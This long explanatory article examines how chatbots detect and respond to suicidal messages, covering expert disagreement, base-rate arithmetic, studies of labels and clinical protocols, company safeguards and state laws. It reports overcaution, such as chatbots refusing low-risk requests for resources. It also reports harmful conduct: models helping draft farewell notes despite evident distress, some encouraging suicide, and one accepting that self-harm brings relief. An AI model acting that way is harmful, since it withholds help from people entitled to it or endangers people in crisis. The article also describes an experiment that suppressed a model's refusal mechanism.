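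Clinicians barely agreed when they rated the same conversations turn by turn. Their kappa was 0.64 for the criteria applied to the final reply but about 0.03 for individual turns, hardly better than chance. The researchers dropped their planned analysis of how safety changed during a conversation. Courts and others trying to identify the exact message where a chatbot went wrong may face the same difficulty.

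A majority vote, as in the 2011 competition, suits some purposes better than others. Suppose two of five clinicians see risk in the invented message "i think this is the last time we'll talk". Overruling them may be reasonable if a flag sends someone to the person's door. If a flag only leads the chatbot to ask "why the last time?", two clinicians' concern is more than enough. Researchers could also keep the split and train the detector to estimate the share of experts who would be worried, 40 percent in this case, which would let each company choose its own threshold.

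Asking the person about suicidal thoughts is a better standard for judging detection than any vote among readers. Sona's clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts, 50 following a questionnaire and 21 following a conversation. In 30 assessments, the person reported neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt. In 40, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts, a past attempt or both, but was not having suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment. In the remaining one, the person was having suicidal thoughts at the time.

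Those 30 negative assessments aren't necessarily false alarms. The person may have felt better by then, or may not have wanted to confide in a stranger. In Glasner and colleagues' study, the one person with current suicidal thoughts told a clinician by text message about concrete plans, then denied any suicidal intent when police came to check. So even asking someone directly doesn't always establish the correct label.

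### When the signal is one message in 2,000

Even if experts agreed on every label, the rarity of suicidal messages would still be a problem for a detector. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, or 500 in every million. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity would catch 450 of these and miss 50.

With 99 percent specificity, the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,500 messages, or 9,995. That makes 10,445 flags in total, of which 450 are correct, a precision of about 4 percent.

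| Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 99.99% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

Better sensitivity would hardly change this. A detector that caught all 500 messages with 99 percent specificity would still have a precision of just under 5 percent. For most flags to be correct, the false alarm rate among ordinary messages has to be well below one in a thousand.

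One way to reach the rates in the middle row of the table is to check messages in two steps, as Ash's classifier does. Suppose a fast program catches 95 percent of the true cases and wrongly passes on 5 percent of other messages. A slower model then confirms 95 percent of the true cases it receives and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the rest. Together they catch about 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of other messages (5 percent of 2 percent). This assumes that the two steps make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both could easily wrongly flag a dark song lyric.

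Real data from Ash show how much precision depends on the base rate. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the reviewing model's ratings, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55 percent and its specificity 99.2 percent. Precision was this high because 1 percent of the conversations were true cases, twenty times OpenAI's figure for messages. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.05 percent, precision would be about 6 percent.

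That is probably too pessimistic for a general chatbot, since a request for a soup recipe is easier to rule out than a conversation about depression. But the sensitivity of six out of six is uncertain because there were so few cases. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that the true figure could be as low as 54 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinicians' score of 0.86 in Kalinich and colleagues' study. If half the statements expressed suicidal ideation, a reader with 86 percent sensitivity and 86 percent specificity would get that score, but at OpenAI's base rate only 0.3 percent of that reader's flags would be correct. Clinicians would do better than this in practice, because few everyday messages are as hard to classify as test statements.

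Whether a precision of 4 percent is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it displays a phone number, 22 people see it unnecessarily for each person it was meant for, and most of them can ignore it. If it sends police to someone's home, that many false alarms are intolerable. Sona could have a clinician follow up every alert because its 650 participants triggered only 50 alerts from conversations in 30 days.

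Even a correct flag marks only an expression of suicidal ideation or intent, and most people who express either will survive. The figures for ChatGPT give a rough upper limit on the share who die within a week. At the world suicide rate, about 1,400 of its users would die each week. If all of them had told ChatGPT of a plan or intent in their last week, they would make up about one in 870 of the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI estimates show such signs each week. The real share must be lower, since some people who die never write about a plan or intent. The others may still be in great distress, so it is reasonable to offer help to everyone flagged, but not to treat each flag as a prediction of death.

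### People who disclose nothing

A text detector can use only what people write. The Sona study gives an unusually direct view of how much they leave out, because participants also reported on a questionnaire how often they had been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. In the second phase, which admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of 650 participants reported such thoughts at the start.

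Over the next 30 days, which included a repeat of the questionnaire, 172 people triggered at least one alert. The questionnaire produced 234 alerts and the conversations produced 50. Those 50 alerts came from at most 50 people, so the questionnaire alone alerted clinicians to at least 122 of the 172.

The detector doesn't seem to be at fault. Clinicians reviewed the available conversations of people who had triggered an alert or reported suicidal thoughts, and found no active suicidal ideation that the system had missed. Many of these people had apparently reported something on the questionnaire that they never told the chatbot. The questionnaire also identified the person who later described concrete plans, on both occasions.

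The gap probably exaggerates how many people were hiding suicidal thoughts. The questionnaire item is broad enough that someone can tick it because of a passing thought of being better off dead. A person who has just answered the question may also see no reason to bring it up again. Knowing that a clinician might call could have made some participants more careful in conversation, though it didn't stop them from answering the questionnaire. Still, the comparison suggests that asking everyone a direct question finds people whom even a perfect reader of their messages would miss.

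A questionnaire can also miss people, because they can answer "not at all". In the meta-analyses that Aubrey DeVinney cites, only about half of the people who died by suicide had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Some of the others may have told a chatbot what they told no one else, as Sophie Rottenberg did for a time. But some suicidal people use a chatbot only for tasks such as shortening a cover letter, so their messages contain no signs of suicidal intent to detect.

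## How should a chatbot respond, and do the codes help it choose?

Suicide-prevention specialists broadly agree that when someone mentions suicidal thoughts, the responder should acknowledge the distress, ask directly about suicide, keep the conversation going, help the person plan for safety and connect them with other people. A chatbot can attempt all of this in text, but it can't sit with the person or drive them to a hospital.

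A safety plan is a short personal guide for moments when someone has suicidal thoughts. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, it covers the person's own warning signs, ways to cope, people they can contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The best time to write one is when the person feels a little steadier, so it doesn't replace a crisis line when they are in crisis.

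### Asking does not plant the idea

Research in clinics doesn't support the fear that asking about suicide will suggest it, though that fear often keeps people from asking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* cites a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues, which found that asking does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. The paper also cites evidence that treatments which address suicide directly have reduced both attempts and deaths.

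This evidence comes from people talking to clinicians and researchers. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a chatbot asks the question, and some people choose a chatbot partly because they don't want to be questioned. Still, a typed question seems unlikely to put the idea of suicide into someone's head if a spoken one does not.

The wording probably matters more. A person can answer yes to "Are you thinking about ending your life?", but a question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" (an invented example) strongly encourages them to say no.

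### Labels alone did not improve replies

A chatbot might reply better if it were told that a detector had found perceived burdensomeness in a message. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with eight language models and 3,247 social media posts: 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a collection annotated for self-harm, and 243 from X.

Each model replied to the posts under four conditions. In the first, it received only the post and a request to answer kindly and helpfully. In the second, it also received labels. For the Reddit posts, these were themes based on Joiner's theory, such as loneliness, burdensomeness and a reduced fear of death. For the other posts, the only label was that human annotators had found self-harm. In the third, a response protocol developed with clinicians replaced the labels, and in the fourth, the model received both the labels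 and the protocol.

Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked every reply for 29 possible faults. Its input did not show which model or condition had produced the reply. The faults included missing signs of suicide risk, giving wrong information about sources of help, and agreeing with a person's harsh judgement of themselves. For replies to Reddit posts, the table shows the percentage with at least one fault.

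| Model | Post only | With labels | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

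The labels significantly increased faulty replies in four models (GPT-4o mini, Phi-4-mini, Llama and Gemma) and significantly reduced them in none. On the other two collections, the plain self-harm label reduced faults in five of 16 comparisons, increased them in three and made no significant difference in eight. Gemma did worst, with its share of faulty replies on the posts from X rising from 24 to 67 percent, mainly because it gave more inaccurate information. Across the study, inaccurate information included irrelevant or unreliable sources of help and more drastic steps than the post called for.

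Part of the harm on Reddit may come from the prompt, which instructed the models to let the labels guide their sensitivity but not to mention them explicitly. A model that followed this strictly might have avoided the subject of suicide altogether, and the judge would then have recorded a missed risk. Missed risks made up nearly all of the increase in faults on Reddit. So the study is good evidence that a label alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that knowing the themes makes a model respond worse.

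### What the protocol told the models to do

The protocol has three levels. At the crisis level, the model writes a reply of under about 150 words that plainly expresses concern, acknowledges the distress, gives emergency and crisis-line numbers, encourages the person to contact someone they trust, and asks whether they are safe right now. It offers no coping exercises or advice. At the elevated level, it asks about suicidal thoughts and may suggest one simple way of coping. At the standard level, it just helps, and doesn't raise suicide unless the post gives a reason to.

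Without any labels, the protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of the 24 comparisons across models and collections. However, this condition still relied on some of the same themes, because the model had to choose the level itself using criteria that mention burden, hopelessness and isolation. Goel and colleagues therefore compared themes without instructions to instructions for handling them.

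The criteria are debatable. A post that expresses only hopelessness is placed at the elevated level, while one that expresses only feeling like a burden stays at the standard level. A model following these rules could answer "my kids would have it easier without me" (an invented message) with tips for tired parents. There are reasons in both notes and chats to swap the two levels, since "it never gets better" has many more innocent meanings than the message about the kids.

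Labels helped in some cases when combined with the protocol. With the protocol alone, 16.5 percent of Gemini's replies to posts from X were faulty, about the same as without it. When the label determined the level, this fell to 2.1 percent. Without labels, Gemini had probably put many of these posts at the standard level and then followed the instruction not to mention suicide. On Reddit, adding labels to the protocol cut Phi-4-mini's refusals and other failures to engage from 10.7 to 0.7 percent.

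Making a chatbot refuse less often can make its replies worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with refusal in Phi-4-mini. They tested it on a set of Reddit posts that included every post it had refused to answer. Refusals became rarer, but the share of faulty replies rose from 45 to 71 percent. When the researchers instead kept the protocol and restored the pattern, refusals increased somewhat, but only 3.7 percent of replies were faulty. The protocol evidently improved what the model said, as well as its willingness to reply.

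The drop to about 3 percent probably overstates the improvement. The protocol tells the model to do much of what the judge checks for, and a short reply with a crisis number leaves little room for factual errors. The models also answered single posts rather than conversations, and six of the eight were small open models. Gemini, probably the strongest of the eight, had the fewest faults to begin with, and the labels hardly changed its results on Reddit. A better score from an automated judge also doesn't show that a suicidal person would find the reply helpful.

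### Fewer invitations to keep talking

A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation*, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who each revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message. They checked 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025, for five things: naming the risk, showing concern, encouraging the person to seek support, naming a specific service, and inviting the person to say more.

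OLMo almost always showed concern and encouraged people to seek support. It named a specific service in 41 percent of replies but invited the person to continue the conversation in only 14 percent. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. After a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 percent at the start to 0.8 percent by the seventh message. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to name the risk, so a failure to detect it can't fully explain the decline.

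Every message both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer, so length alone could have caused the decline that the study interprets as withdrawal in response to risk. A control conversation of seven messages about a kitchen renovation would have helped separate the effects of risk and length. The result also comes from one model, roughly as capable as GPT-4o mini, and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors.

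The odds that OLMo would name a specific service were 40 times higher after a disclosed suicide attempt than after an expression of hopelessness. That order of priority is sensible, but the difference suggests that someone who expressed only hopelessness, a theme familiar from suicide notes, would often have received general encouragement.

### Questions of intermediate risk

RAND, a research organisation, tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide, not how they respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that 13 clinicians rated 30 questions by how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, producing 9,000 answers.

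None of the chatbots ever directly answered the most dangerous questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk, such as those about statistics, but Gemini did so only 25 percent of the time. For questions one step below the most dangerous, ChatGPT answered directly 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent.

ChatGPT was cautious about some questions but made mistakes with others. It often refused to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, a question clinicians had rated as low risk. It also repeatedly gave an outdated crisis-line number. These results date from late 2024, and nobody seems to have published results for the same 30 questions on late-2026 models.

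Newer tests show progress, though they use different questions. *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 clinical vignettes, 20 at each of three levels of risk. As the risk rose, the model more often acknowledged it and provided crisis resources, and it suggested coping skills only when there was no suicidal risk. But it missed implied suicidal thoughts in one ambiguous vignette.

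The most common problem in 2026 seems to be that chatbots fail to refer people to help. In *DistressBench*, models usually recognised distress, but Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) reported that the models frequently did not refer people to resources. Voss's *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (2026) puts the failure rate at about 35 percent of test conversations, not 35 percent of chatbots as the headline says.

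Written instructions still make a large difference to the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in which another model played a person in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows the share of conversations that each model handled appropriately with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a conversation.

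| Model | With Claude.ai's system prompt | Without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94% | 60% | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90% | 69% | 21 |

Without the prompt, the differences between models are within the margins of error, which range from 9 to 14 points. The gains from the prompt are much larger. As in *Risk and Refusal*, the gains could partly reflect instructions written to match the grading, since the same company wrote the prompt and the grading criteria. The gains also mean that a person may get a much worse reply from the same model in another company's app if the developer hasn't added similar instructions.

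Fable 5.1 also asked people directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. Its replies changed in the direction clinicians recommend, while OLMo's did not. Fable 5.1's main weakness was a tendency to accept that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging self-harm. It also sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help.

### Choosing the next question

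In *Risk and Refusal*, the labels worked best when they selected a set of instructions. A code from a suicide note could similarly help by suggesting what the chatbot should ask next. The table applies this idea to a farewell, a burden statement and a request for help with a letter.

| Message | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| "i think this is the last time we'll talk" | "Why the last time?" |
| The same message, a week after the person disclosed suicidal thoughts | "Last week you told me you'd thought about ending your life. Is that why this is the last time?" |
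| "my kids would have it easier without me" | "That's a painful thing to believe. When you say 'without me', are you thinking about ending your life?" |
| "make this letter to my parents kinder", with a letter that sounds final | "This reads like a goodbye. Are you thinking about ending your life?" |

These messages and replies are invented, and no study has tested replies chosen this way. The first reply is mild because most people who say goodbye to a chatbot are just leaving. If someone answers "I'm switching to another app", the chatbot can wish them luck. The burden statement justifies asking the direct question straight away.

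A request for help with a farewell note is the hardest case, because the chatbot has been asked to complete a task. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Newer models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes when a person's distress was apparent.

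When someone wants help with a farewell letter, the chatbot should first ask whether they are thinking about suicide. Refusing every such letter would be a poor solution, since people also write them before emigrating, and the question delays help for an emigrant only briefly. If the person says yes, the chatbot should not polish the note, but it can stay in the conversation. It might reply, "I won't help with this letter, but I'm not going anywhere. Are you safe right now, and who could be with you tonight?" It should also give a crisis number, and could offer to help the person tell their parents how bad things have become.

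A chatbot needs much less certainty to ask whether someone is suicidal than to respond in other ways. If a company considers missing a suicidal person 50 times as bad as asking someone who isn't suicidal, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the person is suicidal exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 expresses suicidal ideation or intent. If burden statements were 100 times as common in those messages as in others, a message containing one would have about a 5 percent chance of expressing either, which is enough to justify asking.

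That is enough to justify a question, but far from enough to justify contacting a relative if the company thinks a wrong alert is as bad as a missed one, because the threshold would then be 50 percent. Both the 50 and the 100 are invented, and researchers would need to measure the second. But the calculation shows how a signal too weak to classify a person could still improve a conversation.

The person's answer is then better evidence than the code. A "yes" discloses suicidal thoughts, and a specific explanation makes an innocent meaning more likely. A bare "no" is harder to interpret, since people sometimes deny suicidal thoughts to avoid worrying anyone. After a bare "no", the chatbot shouldn't repeat the question in every reply, but it should still take the original message into account.

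### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. In October 2025, it reported that its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Those scores came from an automated grader. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

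Across several mental health topics, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If half the replies were desirable, guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54. A score of 91 percent therefore means that ChatGPT usually followed OpenAI's guidelines, not that 91 percent of clinicians would approve of its replies.

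Some of this disagreement is about the chatbot's role. At the crisis level, the *Risk and Refusal* protocol calls for a brief reply that connects the person to human help, with no coping exercises. The OLMo study's clinicians also looked for an invitation to keep talking. A reply can do both, but a clinician who worries that people will depend on a chatbot will want a shorter conversation than one who worries that people will feel dismissed. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that Claude provided crisis resources but often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer. It recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, and Anthropic requires users to be adults.

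In May 2026, OpenAI tried to improve ChatGPT's replies when warning signs appear over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50 percent in long conversations, and by 39 percent with notes carried over from earlier conversations. The company did not publish the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

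ChatGPT can also involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer, who has to accept. If an automated system detects a possible serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, but no part of the chat.

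Anthropic leaves more of the decision to the person. Its crisis banner lists local helplines and links to a five-minute safety plan from Koko, a mental health nonprofit. The person can dismiss the banner, and it won't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Neither the helplines nor Koko receives the conversation.

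A chatbot can easily combine these measures with a good question in its reply. A banner can't replace the question, because someone who has just written that their children would be better off without them may see a phone number alone as a way of ending the discussion.

### What California and New York require

*What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) reports that two American state laws now require a crisis protocol. California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, both enacted in 2025, apply only to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Both laws require operators to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

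New York's law requires operators to have a protocol that includes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and expressions of self-harm. California's requires them to publish their protocol and to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. From July 2027, California will also require them to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued.

Neither law prescribes a particular method, so a company could use themes from suicide notes but doesn't have to. It is also unclear what would count as evidence-based. Clinicians have standard questionnaires, but these require asking the person questions, while most detectors only read what the person has already written. Anthropic says in its published protocol that it uses evidence-based methods to assess how specific and imminent a risk is, but doesn't name any.

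California's annual count of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company could double its count by lowering the threshold for showing a banner, without finding many more people at risk. A low count might mean that few users were suicidal or that the detector missed most of those who were. Asking a random sample of consenting users about suicidal thoughts would be a much better measure, but it would raise privacy problems.

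### When a response costs more than it helps

False alarms do more harm when the response involves someone other than the user. An unnecessary message to a trusted contact can start a frightening conversation and reveal something the user wanted to keep private. Companies should therefore require much stronger evidence before involving another person than before asking the user a question.

OpenAI's trusted contact feature handles this fairly well. The user chooses the contact in advance and is told that the contact may get a message, and a human reviews the case before any message is sent. But the review lets strangers at the company see something the user may have told nobody else. The feature can't help people who have no one to nominate, and those who most want to hide suicidal thoughts from their families are probably the least likely to turn it on.

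Notes carried between conversations create a less visible privacy risk. They help a chatbot interpret a phrase like "the last time" differently when it comes a week after a disclosure. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make later replies needlessly cautious, and the person might never learn why. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

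A chatbot that overreacts may also lose the person's trust. Many people confide in chatbots because they fear what a relative or clinician would do, and some say it helped to mention suicide without anyone calling the police. If every dark remark triggers a script or an alert, they may go back to saying nothing. But a chatbot that never encourages them to involve anyone else can make it easier to hide a crisis from people who could help.

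Asking a question and then staying in the conversation is a reasonable compromise, provided the chatbot doesn't promise secrecy to keep the person talking. The *Risk and Refusal* protocol forbids the chatbot from promising confidentiality or falsely claiming to have contacted someone. Anthropic counts it as an improvement that Fable 5.1 did not assure people that calling a crisis line could never lead to contact with emergency services. Honesty about this may deter some people from calling, but someone who discovers that the assurance was false may not ask for help again.
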